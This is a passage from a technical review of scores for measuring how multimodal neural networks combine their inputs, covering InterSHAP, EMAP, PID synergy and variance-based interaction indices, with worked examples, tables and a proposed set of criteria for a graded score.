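The networks are Cox models, which predict the logarithm of a patient's relative risk. The team measured interaction in this log-risk because taking the exponential turns sums into products, so the risk itself can show interaction even when the effects on the log-risk simply add. For example, if the tissue and the genes each add 0.69 to the log-risk, each doubles the risk and together they quadruple it. The second difference is then 0 for the log-risk but 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for the risk.

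The masking method made a larger difference than the choice of network. For cross-attention, InterSHAP was 3.03% when the average embedding replaced a missing modality, 3.51% when another patient's embedding did, and 12.13% when zeros did. This increase of 9 percentage points is five times the largest difference between the four designs. The team attributes it to zeros being unlike any real embedding, and warns that high scores in other studies may have the same cause.

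InterSHAP also varied between patients. Those with above-median scores survived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 for the rest. The high-scoring patients were also older and more often had glioblastoma, the most aggressive type. The team rightly warns against treating the score as a new medical measurement, since it is calculated from the model's predictions, which are meant to correlate with survival.

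### An error in the formula

The printed formula differs from the original InterSHAP formula. For each patient it uses the two Shapley values and half of the second difference:

score = |½Δ| / ( |φ(tissue)| + |φ(genes)| + |½Δ| )

Each Shapley value already contains half of the interaction. If a model's output is pure interaction, all three terms in the denominator equal |½Δ|, so the score is one third. The original formula gives 100% because it removes the interaction from the main effects. Yet Swift and colleagues report 99.7% on artificial XOR data, so their code may not follow the printed formula.

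A misprint in the paper's worked example hides the problem. The log-risk is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with tissue, 0.6 with genes and 1.05 with both. The Shapley values are 0.425 for tissue and 0.625 for genes, which already add up to 1.05. The paper gives the value for genes as 0.6, so the two values and the interaction of 0.025 appear to add up to 1.05.

If the code follows the printed formula, its scores are too low. When all the effects have the same sign, 3.03% corresponds to about 6% under the original formula, and 4.82% to about 10%. The printed formula also adds up absolute values across patients, whereas global InterSHAP averages first, so opposite effects cancel. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Wenderoth and colleagues unless the code turns out to differ from the formula. Comparing the four designs with each other is safer because their scores were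 all calculated the same way.

### Training objectives meant to increase synergy

Other researchers try to increase interaction by changing how they train a network. Several of them use InterSHAP to check whether this worked.

*InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) hides random tokens from each modality before fusion, several times per example. It trains the network so that each partial version still matches the complete one or, when labels are available, still gives the right label. A Gaussian approximation replaces the average over infinitely many masks.

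Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, add a second fusion network for synergy. They train its output to match the ordinary fused output for an altered copy of the same example, and penalise that output for resembling the features of either modality alone.

MSCR, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes only the fusion network. It penalises predictions that change too much when one modality is shuffled, and rewards joint predictions that are better than the average of two single-modality predictions. Both terms are weighted more heavily on examples that cannot be classified confidently from either modality alone. The baseline, MCR, balances the modalities but is not designed to increase synergy.

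The table shows average InterSHAP and accuracy, both in percent, without and with each objective. UR-FUNNY is about humour, MIMIC contains the intensive-care records, and MUTE and MAMI contain hateful and misogynistic memes. The last three datasets in the table contain videos with sound.

| Method | Dataset | InterSHAP: without | With | Accuracy: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfMasking | UR-FUNNY | 5.30 | 9.25 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
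| | MIMIC | 1.19 | 1.67 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| | MUTE | 0.25 | 8.91 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| | MAMI | 3.81 | 6.73 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| Interaction bottleneck | UR-FUNNY | 5.78 | 7.32 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| | MIMIC | 1.34 | 2.54 | – | 68.1 |
| MSCR | CREMA-D (emotions) | 5.22 | 10.31 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| | AVE (events) | 4.74 | 9.16 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| | UCF101 (actions) | 12.10 | 18.21 | 52.9 | 54.4 |

InterSHAP rose in all nine comparisons. The increases were statistically significant for InfMasking (8 runs) and the interaction bottleneck (15 runs). The bottleneck paper also used two smaller test sets, with 686 and 138 examples, but InterSHAP was too noisy on them to compare any methods.

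### More interaction or more confidence?

A higher InterSHAP score doesn't necessarily mean that a network combines its inputs more. As in the earlier logistic example, converting additive evidence into probabilities creates interaction, and the amount depends on how confident the model is. If each modality adds 1 unit of evidence, the InterSHAP score is 15%. If training doubles the evidence, the score rises to 27%, although the evidence is still additive.

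MSCR's results probably have a similar explanation. In its default design, each modality has its own encoder, and the fusion layer adds a linear function of the audio features to a linear function of the video features, so the raw class scores are additive however the network is trained. If the InterSHAP tests used this default, all the interaction they measured comes from converting raw scores into probabilities.

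MSCR's synergy objective does not require functional interaction either. Suppose two single-modality predictors each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.7. Their average is also 0.7, for a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. A joint model that adds their log-odds gives the correct class 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, for a loss of 0.17. This is 0.19 lower than the average's loss, and the required margin is only 0.05. The objective rewards combining the two pieces of evidence properly, which is useful, but a model can do that additively.

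Chen and colleagues also tested a transformer as the fusion network, which can multiply information from the two modalities together. InterSHAP scores for those models, calculated from raw class scores, would be much better evidence that MSCR increases functional interaction.

The networks in the other two studies use transformers for fusion, so their higher scores could reflect real functional interaction. Confidence could also contribute, and measuring raw scores would separate the two effects.

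### What accuracy adds

A rise in InterSHAP could be useless or even harmful, as the high score of the network trained on random data suggests. This is less likely if accuracy also rises, but the interaction may still not have caused the improvement, because a training objective can also improve how the model uses each modality separately.

On MUTE, the network trained without InfMasking had almost no interaction, and its accuracy of 64.1% was no better than the 64.3% of a model that used only the images. It may have been largely ignoring the text. With InfMasking, accuracy rose to 70.0% and InterSHAP to 8.91%, although InterSHAP varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The network very likely began to use both modalities, but the gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that they interacted, because an additive network that began to use the text would also become more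 accurate.

When Wen and colleagues removed one modality completely at test time, the networks trained with InfMasking were more accurate than the baseline in six of eight cases. This is direct evidence that InfMasking helps with single modalities, as one would expect from training on incomplete inputs. Ordinary random masking, without the Gaussian approximation, raised average accuracy over five datasets from 68.1% to 70.8%. The full method reached 71.7%, so most of the gain came from the masking.

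Comparing methods gives another reason not to equate interaction with performance. On UR-FUNNY, InfMasking has the higher InterSHAP score (9.25% against 7.32%), but the interaction bottleneck has the higher accuracy (65.4% against 64.3%). On MIMIC, their accuracy is the same, although the bottleneck's InterSHAP score is 1.5 times InfMasking's.

### Synergy estimates before fusion

Wen and colleagues also report PID estimates, in which synergy about the true label rose with InfMasking from 0.036 to 0.047 nats on UR-FUNNY and from 0.073 to 0.087 on MAMI, with similar relative increases on two other datasets. These estimates use the encoders' outputs before fusion, so they suggest that the encoders preserve more information that is useful when the modalities are combined, but they don't show whether the fusion network uses it.

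The estimates are also small enough for chance to matter. The team sorts the encoder outputs into groups, as in CVX. With ten groups per modality and UR-FUNNY's 1,058 test examples, chance alone would add about 0.04 nats to synergy minus redundancy, roughly as much as the estimates themselves. The absolute amounts would then mean little, but the increase may still be real because chance affects both networks.

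Fang and colleagues go further and use PID to guide reweighting in training. A later increase in the PID estimates would be weak evidence that the reweighting worked, because training may raise them partly by exploiting the estimator's errors, such as those behind the impossible totals on POPE. Accuracy on new data would be a more independent check.

Self-captioning, from the study that applied LSMI to images and text, increases redundancy instead. If a caption repeats a detail that was only in the photograph, information that was unique to the image becomes redundant. This could make a model more reliable, for example when the image is blurred, without increasing synergy. The best type of information to encourage depends on the task.

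### Removing what one modality can provide

Two of the methods try to isolate synergy by removing what the modalities provide separately. It is difficult to do this with simple geometry.

The interaction bottleneck penalises the synergy features when their cosine similarity to a single modality's features is too large. But vectors at right angles can contain the same information. For example, if b is a single bit coded as −1 or +1, the vectors (b, 0) and (0, b) are always at right angles, yet b can be read from either one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective only encourages synergy and does not provably recover the synergy term of PID.

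In *SynCo*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) use a linear function to predict the fused features from the features of each modality alone. They apply an additional training objective to the residual, which is the fused features minus this prediction. They prove that the residual adds at least S bits of information about the label to what the prediction provides, if the fused features retain all the relevant information and the prediction contains no more than R + U₁ + U₂.

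They test the second condition with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features. These are a poor test of how much information is present, because a failed probe shows only that the synergy is not linearly readable. Suppose the label is the XOR of two bits, and the linear prediction keeps each bit in its own coordinate. No linear probe can compute the XOR from those coordinates, but together they determine it completely. The prediction then contains the full bit of synergy, although R + U₁ + U₂ is zero.

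The residual can also contain information other than synergy. If the fused features include the square of an image feature, a linear prediction will usually miss part of that square, even though it depends on the image alone. Yarici and AlRegib acknowledge that such nonlinear information may remain.

### Answers that only the joint model gets right

One can also count the examples that a multimodal model gets right when both single-modality models are wrong. Yang and colleagues use this count to test DMIL, which separates the features into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, makes a prediction from each and combines the predictions with learned weights. They compare DMIL with ordinary joint training and with an ensemble of separately trained single-modality models. All values are percentages of the questions, and the last column is the accuracy minus the count.

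| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Only the joint model right | Other correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Ensemble | 58.03 | 0 | 58.03 |
| | Joint training | 67.69 | 9.48 | 58.21 |
| | DMIL | 70.08 | 11.44 | 58.64 |
| CLEVR | Ensemble | 58.35 | 0 | 58.35 |
| | Joint training | 62.65 | 7.53 | 55.12 |
| | DMIL | 63.08 | 9.69 | 53.39 |

On VQA 2.0, most of DMIL's improvement over joint training comes from questions that neither single-modality model answered correctly. On CLEVR, DMIL gained 2.2 points on such questions but lost 1.7 on the others, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Counting only the correct answers to such questions would make the two results look equally good.

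The count doesn't prove functional interaction. Suppose a model scores three classes by adding the evidence from video and sound, and the correct answer is B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Video alone gives A and sound alone gives C, but the additive model sums the two and gives B, the correct answer. The count also rises if the single-modality models are poor, because there are then more examples that only the joint model gets right.

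Chen and colleagues also report the joint model's accuracy on only those examples that the single-modality predictors get wrong. MSCR raised this accuracy in every setting, for instance from 10.1% to 18.4% on CREMA-D with the simpler encoders. The largest increase, from 4.9% to 34.4%, was for video and text on MOSI, a collection of opinion videos. MOSI has only two classes here, so random guessing would be right on half of these examples. MCR's 4.9% therefore mostly indicates that its joint model nearly always agreed with its single-modality predictors when both were wrong.

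The sevenfold increase in rescued examples on MOSI also cannot come from functional interaction if the model used the default additive layer. The fusion layer must then have weighted the features differently from the separate predictors, or used a different cut-off. The change helped overall, but accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 76.8%, a much smaller increase than that in rescued examples.

### A controlled test of synergy

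Artificial data provide a clearer test because the researchers decide what the label depends on. Each image in Trifeature has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each example is a pair of images. In the redundancy task, both images have the same shape, and a linear classifier must identify it from the trained features. The uniqueness task is to identify the texture of one image. The synergy task is to decide whether the first image's texture and the second image's colour form a pair on a fixed list, such as stripes and red.

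The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing gives 10% on the first two tasks and 50% on the third. InfMasking builds on CoMM, an earlier training method.

| Training method | Redundancy | Uniqueness | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the two images | 100.0 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| Aligning them and training each separately | 99.7 | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| CoMM | 99.9 | 86.8 | 71.4 |
| InfMasking | 99.9 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
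| Interaction bottleneck | 99.9 | 89.8 | 79.1 |

Yarici and AlRegib report a 5.98% gain over their baseline on the synergy task. This is better evidence of interaction than a higher InterSHAP score on memes or videos, because neither image in the task should reveal on its own whether the texture and colour match.

Even so, accuracy above 50% does not require functional interaction. If the textures are numbered from 1 to 10 and each colour has the same number as its matching texture, an additive model can subtract the colour's number from the texture's and answer "match" whenever the result is zero or more. It will be right for every matching pair and half of the mismatched ones. If matches and mismatches are equally common, and all mismatches are equally likely, its accuracy is 75%, and no additive model can do better.

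CoMM's 71.4% is below this limit, so an additive model could have achieved it. InfMasking and the interaction bottleneck exceed the limit by only 2 and 4 points on average, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 3.0 points across runs. They probably learned some functional interaction, though much less than the perfect rule requires.

The result for InfMasking also depends on how the network stores its features. InfMasking's synergy accuracy was highest when training hid 70% of the tokens. If one token contained the texture and another the colour, both would be visible only 9% of the time, so the network could rarely learn from the combination. InfMasking can therefore help only if each feature is spread over several tokens, which makes the tokens within a modality redundant.

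## A common test: which scores track degrees of interaction

Chen and colleagues report that MSCR roughly doubled global InterSHAP on CREMA-D, from 5.2% to 10.3%. We can conclude that interaction doubled too only if the score is graded, meaning that it rises steadily with the amount of interaction. Most tests of these scores used data from the two ends of the scale, where the answer depends either on one modality or on a perfect XOR of both, so a score can pass them and still be misleading for data in between.

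Wenderoth and colleagues did test some intermediate cases in an appendix. They used a design from Liang and colleagues, with one random vector for each modality and a third that both modalities share. The label depends on whether the sum of certain numbers from these vectors exceeds 0.5. In the two mixed datasets, the numbers come partly from each modality's own vector. The table shows InterSHAP in percent.

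| Version | Unique 1 | Unique 2 | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| Local | 9.3 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 22.1 | 22.3 |

They conclude that InterSHAP measures gradations accurately. The mixtures fall between uniqueness and synergy, but nobody knows the correct percentages, so the test can only check whether the scores are in the right order. The labels are also poorly suited to testing functional interaction, because a model can add up the relevant numbers and compare the total with 0.5. Its raw scores can therefore be additive on all six datasets, and much of the measured interaction may come from converting them into probabilities.

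### Models with a known amount of interaction

A stricter test needs models whose interaction is known exactly. The comparison below is a new calculation, not a published result. Each model has the form

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₁x₂

The inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the model outputs "yes" when f is positive. At λ = 0, f equals the first input, so it is additive. At λ = 1, f is the product of the inputs, which is XOR with the answers swapped. For λ between 0 and 1, f equals x₁ when x₂ is +1, and (1 − 2λ)x₁ when x₂ is −1.

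Masking an input means averaging the output over its two possible values. This gives

v(both) = f, v(first) = (1 − λ)x₁, v(second) = 0, v(none) = 0

and so Δ = λx₁x₂. The first modality has a main effect of size 1 − λ, the second has none, and the interaction has size λ. Local InterSHAP is therefore the same for every example:

λ / (1 − λ + 0 + λ) = λ

The variance of the output is (1 − λ)² from the main effect plus λ² from the interaction, so the interaction's share of the variance is

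λ² / [(1 − λ)² + λ²]

The last column of the table is a control, the additive model (x₁ + x₂)/2. EMAP and SHAPE need correct labels, so the test uses the model's own decisions as labels. Stars mark values that depend on ties, which are broken by a coin toss. A tie occurs when the output is exactly 0, which happens at λ = 0.5 whenever x₂ is −1, and in the control whenever the inputs differ.

| Score | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Additive control |
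|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local InterSHAP | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Interaction's share of variance | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Global InterSHAP, predicted class's score | 0% | 50%* | 100% | 0%* |
| EMAP, accuracy lost (points) | 0 | 25* | 50 | 0* |
| SHAPE, cooperation (points) | 0 | 25* | 50 | 0* |
| MultiSHAP, average synergy ratio | 0.5 | 0.75* | 1 | undefined |
| PID synergy, firm decision (bits) | 0 | 0.31* | 1 | 0.31* |
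| PID synergy, sampled decision (bits) | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| PID synergy, exact output (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only local InterSHAP and the variance share both rise steadily and give the additive control a zero.

### Why some scores jump

EMAP replaces the output with (1 − λ)x₁, which always has the same sign as x₁. Below λ = 0.5, the model's decision also follows x₁, so removing the interaction changes no decisions. Above 0.5, the decision follows x₁x₂, and EMAP gets half of the answers wrong. The drop in accuracy is the same at λ = 0.51 and λ = 1. SHAPE also jumps at 0.5 because it too counts correct decisions.

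Global InterSHAP jumps for a different reason. Suppose the model's score for "yes" is f and its score for "no" is −f. At λ = 0.25, the score of the predicted class is 0.75 + 0.25x₂. The interaction term, 0.25x₂, is positive in half of the examples and negative in the other half, so it averages to zero. At λ = 0.75, the score is the same, but now the interaction is the constant 0.75 and the main effect is 0.25x₂, so the main effect averages to zero. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore comes entirely from averaging before taking absolute values.

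This result depends on which output the score explains. Wenderoth and colleagues state that they use "the highest class probability". They must have fixed the class before masking, as in the calculation here, rather than choosing the highest class again after each masking, because the average starting probability for B cells was 0.007 and the highest of four class probabilities is never below 0.25.

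Wang and Wang's synergy ratio, applied here to one patch and one word, depends only on the signs of the interactions, so it is already 0.5 at λ = 0.01.

The jumps are sharp partly because each input takes only two values. If x₁ and x₂ are instead independent standard Gaussians, EMAP changes a decision whenever x₂ is below −(1 − λ)/λ, which happens more often as λ rises.

| λ | EMAP, accuracy lost (points) | Global InterSHAP | Share of variance |
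|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 36.9 | 90% | 90% |

Both scores now change gradually, but they still barely respond to weak interactions. They can also exaggerate changes. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.30 increases global InterSHAP more than sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the variance share rises only from 10% to 16%. A doubling of global InterSHAP, like the one on CREMA-D, could therefore come from a much smaller increase in interaction, or from less cancellation. Reporting local InterSHAP as well would help distinguish these explanations.

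Local InterSHAP no longer equals λ when the inputs are Gaussian. At λ = 0.5 it averages 39%, because many examples have x₂ close to zero and therefore little interaction.

### Synergy in bits

PID gives three different results for the same models, depending on what counts as the prediction.

When the target is the yes-or-no decision, the information is entirely unique to the first modality below λ = 0.5 and entirely synergistic above it. PID cannot track degrees of interaction with this target, because the decision changes only at λ = 0.5.

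The result is more gradual if the model draws its answer at random, saying "yes" with probability sigmoid(βf). The sigmoid is the logistic function, and β sets how confident the model is. The second input alone still provides no information about the answer. Redundancy and the second modality's uniqueness are therefore zero under any non-negative PID, and synergy is whatever the first input does not provide:

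S = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p = sigmoid(β), q = sigmoid(β(1 − 2λ)), and H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The table uses β = 4. At λ = 0.5, a very large β gives a total of 0.5 bits, of which 0.31 are synergy and 0.19 are unique to the first modality. At any other λ, a very large β brings back the step, because the sampled answer is almost always the firm one.

When β is very small, however, synergy's share of the total information approaches the interaction's share of the variance, but only because the second input carries no information about the output on its own. The additive control has the same synergy as the λ = 0.5 model at every β, because the two models output +1, −1 and 0 at the same rates as each other and the first input is equally informative about both. The control's synergy comes from adding two inputs that each give only partial information about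 the output, as in the earlier example of summing two bits.

The exact output is the worst choice of target. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1 except 0.5, the four input pairs give four different outputs, so the output identifies both inputs. As in the two-bit copy, the Bertschinger definition then gives 1 bit of uniqueness to each modality and no synergy. Synergy is zero even at λ = 0.99, when the model is almost a pure product, whereas the additive control has 1 bit of synergy.

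### Variance-based indices

The variance share comes from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a model's inputs affect its output. Its main tools are Sobol' indices, which *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) defines through functional ANOVA. A modality's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains alone. Its total index also includes every interaction it takes part in. A large gap between the two indicates strong interactions, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains. At λ = 0.75, the first modality has a first-order index of 10% and a total index of 100%, while the second has 0% and 90%. The gap for both is 90 points, which is the interaction's share.

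Running EMAP produces all the numbers needed for this calculation, which uses no labels or decisions. The total variance is the variance of all the outputs in EMAP's table, and the interaction's part is the mean squared difference between those outputs and the additive predictions.

Another way to estimate the interaction variance, which takes fewer model runs, is to repeatedly pick two texts and two images at random, run the model on all four pairings, and compute the second difference. The average of its square is four times the interaction variance, because the interaction terms of the four pairings are uncorrelated. A thousand draws take 4,000 runs, compared with 250,000 for the full table of 500 examples.

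Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic is closely related to the variance share. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) describes its square as the proportion of variation in a pair's joint effect that an additive model leaves unexplained. For the family above, H² equals the variance share, so H is 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95. It matters whether a paper reports H or H², since an interaction with 10% of the variance has an H of 0.32.

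Researchers also disagree about the statistic's range. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* puts it between 0 and 1, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that it can exceed 1. The second is right when inputs are dependent. Suppose two inputs always share a value x, which is −1, 0 or +1, and the model outputs x₁x₂ − ½x₁². On the actual data the output is ½x², but the calculation splits this into an interaction of x² and a main effect of −½x². The interaction varies twice as much as the output, so H = 2. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also warns that correlated inputs can inflate H.

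The share stays between 0 and 1 if it is computed over all pairings, as in EMAP's table. Even then, there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) makes this point about H, and it applies equally to InterSHAP.

### Masking and realistic inputs

The steady rise of local InterSHAP with λ depends on how the inputs are masked. If masking replaces each input with −1 instead of averaging over its values, the score for the example in which both inputs are +1 is 40% at λ = 0.25, 67% at 0.5, 55% at 0.75 and 50% at 1. A pure product (λ = 1) therefore scores lower than an equal mix of main effect and interaction (λ = 0.5). The glioma study's increase from 3% to 12% under zero masking shows that the choice of masking also matters in trained networks.

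*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of filling in a missing input: a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining inputs, and values that fit the remaining inputs. The first two provably give the same result if the inputs are independent, the function is multilinear (a sum of products, each containing any given input at most once), and the baseline is the average input. The family above meets these conditions, so replacing an input with 0 gives the same scores as averaging over values drawn from the data. Neural networks generally do not meet them.

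Filling in only values that fit the remaining input avoids mismatched pairs, but then additive models can appear to interact. Owen and Prieur show this with a linear function of two correlated Gaussian inputs. Take f = x₁ + x₂, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Someone who knows x₁ expects x₂ to be half of it, so the main effect of x₁ becomes 1.5x₁, and that of x₂ becomes 1.5x₂. These overshoot, and the "interaction" has to correct them:

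f = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂)

The correction has a quarter of the variance of f, even though the model only adds its inputs. The three variances also sum to 5.25, while the variance of f is 3.

*InstaSHAP* describes an alternative that uses each term's covariance with the output. These covariances add up to 3, but the shares are 75%, 75% and −50%, and a negative share of interaction in an additive model is no easier to interpret. For measuring functional interaction, mismatched pairs seem the lesser problem, provided the researcher checks how the model behaves on them.

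### The scale of the output

Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, which has no interaction, and this is why the glioma study measured interaction in log-risk instead of risk. Applying a nonlinear function to a sum does the opposite and creates interaction. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives sin(x₁ + x₂) as an example.

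Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* considered a memory experiment in which the chance of recalling an item falls faster over time in one condition than in another. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, and nobody knows exactly how that probability depends on the quality of the memory, so the result doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus draws four plausible curves relating the two. The interaction remains under two of them, disappears under the third and reverses under the fourth.

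Crossover interactions, in which the order of the outcomes for one factor depends on the other factor, remain under any increasing change of scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call all other interactions removable, because some increasing change of scale makes the two factors' effects additive. They found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the distinction 33 years after Loftus's paper.

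The distinction is also useful for neural networks. In the family above, raising x₂ from −1 to +1 raises the output when x₁ is +1 and lowers it when x₁ is −1. This crossover occurs for every λ above zero, so no increasing change of scale can make these models additive. By contrast, when a network adds up evidence and then converts it into a probability, the interaction in the probability is removable. A rule that requires two signs together is a borderline case, because a strictly increasing change of scale can remove the interaction if each sign has even a tiny positive effect alone, but not if neither has any.

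Testing for a crossover is therefore narrower than testing whether a model is additive on a chosen scale, but the result is more robust. The test does not measure the amount of interaction. Converting the family's outputs into probabilities with β = 4 changes local InterSHAP at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to about 10%, 50% and 90%, even though the interaction is a crossover throughout.

Researchers who measure the amount of interaction have to choose a scale and state it. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for probabilities, log-risk and log-odds. For classifiers, log-odds are usually the best choice, because evidence from separate sources is additive on that scale. The raw score of a single class can mislead, because adding x₁x₂ to the raw score of every class creates an interaction in each score but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.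 The difference between two classes' raw scores, which equals their log-odds, does not have this problem.

### Criteria for a graded score

The table lists eight properties that a score of interaction should have.

| Property | Reason | Scores that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for additive models | Using both inputs is different from combining them | InterSHAP, variance share, EMAP |
| Steady rise | Most real models lie between the extremes | Local InterSHAP, variance share |
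| Known maximum | A value means little without one | InterSHAP with two modalities, variance share, PID |
| No cancellation | Opposite interactions are still interactions | Local InterSHAP, variance share |
| Independence from accuracy | Inaccurate models can interact too | InterSHAP, variance share, PID of predictions |
| Stability under masking | An arbitrary replacement should not decide the result | PID of normal predictions, which needs no masking |
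| Comparability across numbers of modalities | Studies use two, three or more | Variance share |
| Redundancy kept apart from low synergy | Duplicated information differs from a lack of joint information | PID |

The variance share has the most of these properties. Its scores are comparable across numbers of modalities in the sense that a pure joint effect, such as the product of several independent signs, scores 100% for any number of modalities. InterSHAP's score for the same product falls as modalities are added. PID is even harder to extend to more modalities. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* notes that nearly all practical estimators handle exactly two sources and that general estimation for four or more modalities remains largely unsolved.

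No score can have all eight properties, because some conflict. In the copied-input example, a score cannot both distinguish additive models from interactive ones and stay stable under masking. The average, maximum and minimum make the same predictions on all real data, so PID gives all three the same result. A score can distinguish them only by using pairs of inputs that never occur, so its result depends on which pairs the researcher chooses.

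Preventing cancellation also makes it harder to get exactly zero for an additive model, because masking errors accumulate. This happens in local InterSHAP, and squaring has the same effect on estimates of the variance share. A sensible check is to run the same procedure on the model's EMAP predictions, which have no interaction, and see how far the score is from zero.

Independence from accuracy also has a drawback, because a score can then detect interaction that contributes nothing to correct answers, such as the 57.8% in the network that Wenderoth and colleagues trained on random data. Hessel and Lee asked whether interaction improves predictions, and for that question EMAP's dependence on accuracy is an advantage.

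Even the two steadily rising scores can rank models differently. Model A is the family member with λ = 0.25, which has a modest interaction in every example. Model B outputs x₁x₂ in a random 15% of examples, marked by a flag in the first modality, and x₁ in the rest. Local InterSHAP is 25% for A and 15% for B, but the variance share is 10% for A and 15% for B. The variance share uses squared values, so it gives more weight to a few strong interactions than to many weak ones. A claim that one model interacts more than another is therefore safest when both scores rank the models the same way.

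### Matching scores to questions

| Question | Suitable score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does interaction help this model get more answers right? | EMAP's loss of accuracy | A small loss does not mean little interaction |
| How much of the variation in the output comes from interaction? | Variance share, on log-odds | Uses mismatched pairs |
| How much does one prediction depend on interaction? | Local InterSHAP, on log-odds | Sensitive to masking |
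| Does a new training method increase interaction? | Variance share and local InterSHAP together | Use the same masking and output scale throughout |
| Would the interaction survive any change of output scale? | A test for crossovers | Does not give an amount |
| Which words and image regions interact? | MultiSHAP's matrix of pairs, or weighted Banzhaf interactions | The synergy ratio does not measure the amount |
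| Do the modalities duplicate information about the label? | PID redundancy, on the dataset | Depends on the definition and the estimator |
| Does the label carry information that neither modality provides alone? | PID synergy, on the dataset | An additive model may be able to use it |
| How much does the model rely on one modality? | Perceptual Score or MM-SHAP | Neither separates out interaction |
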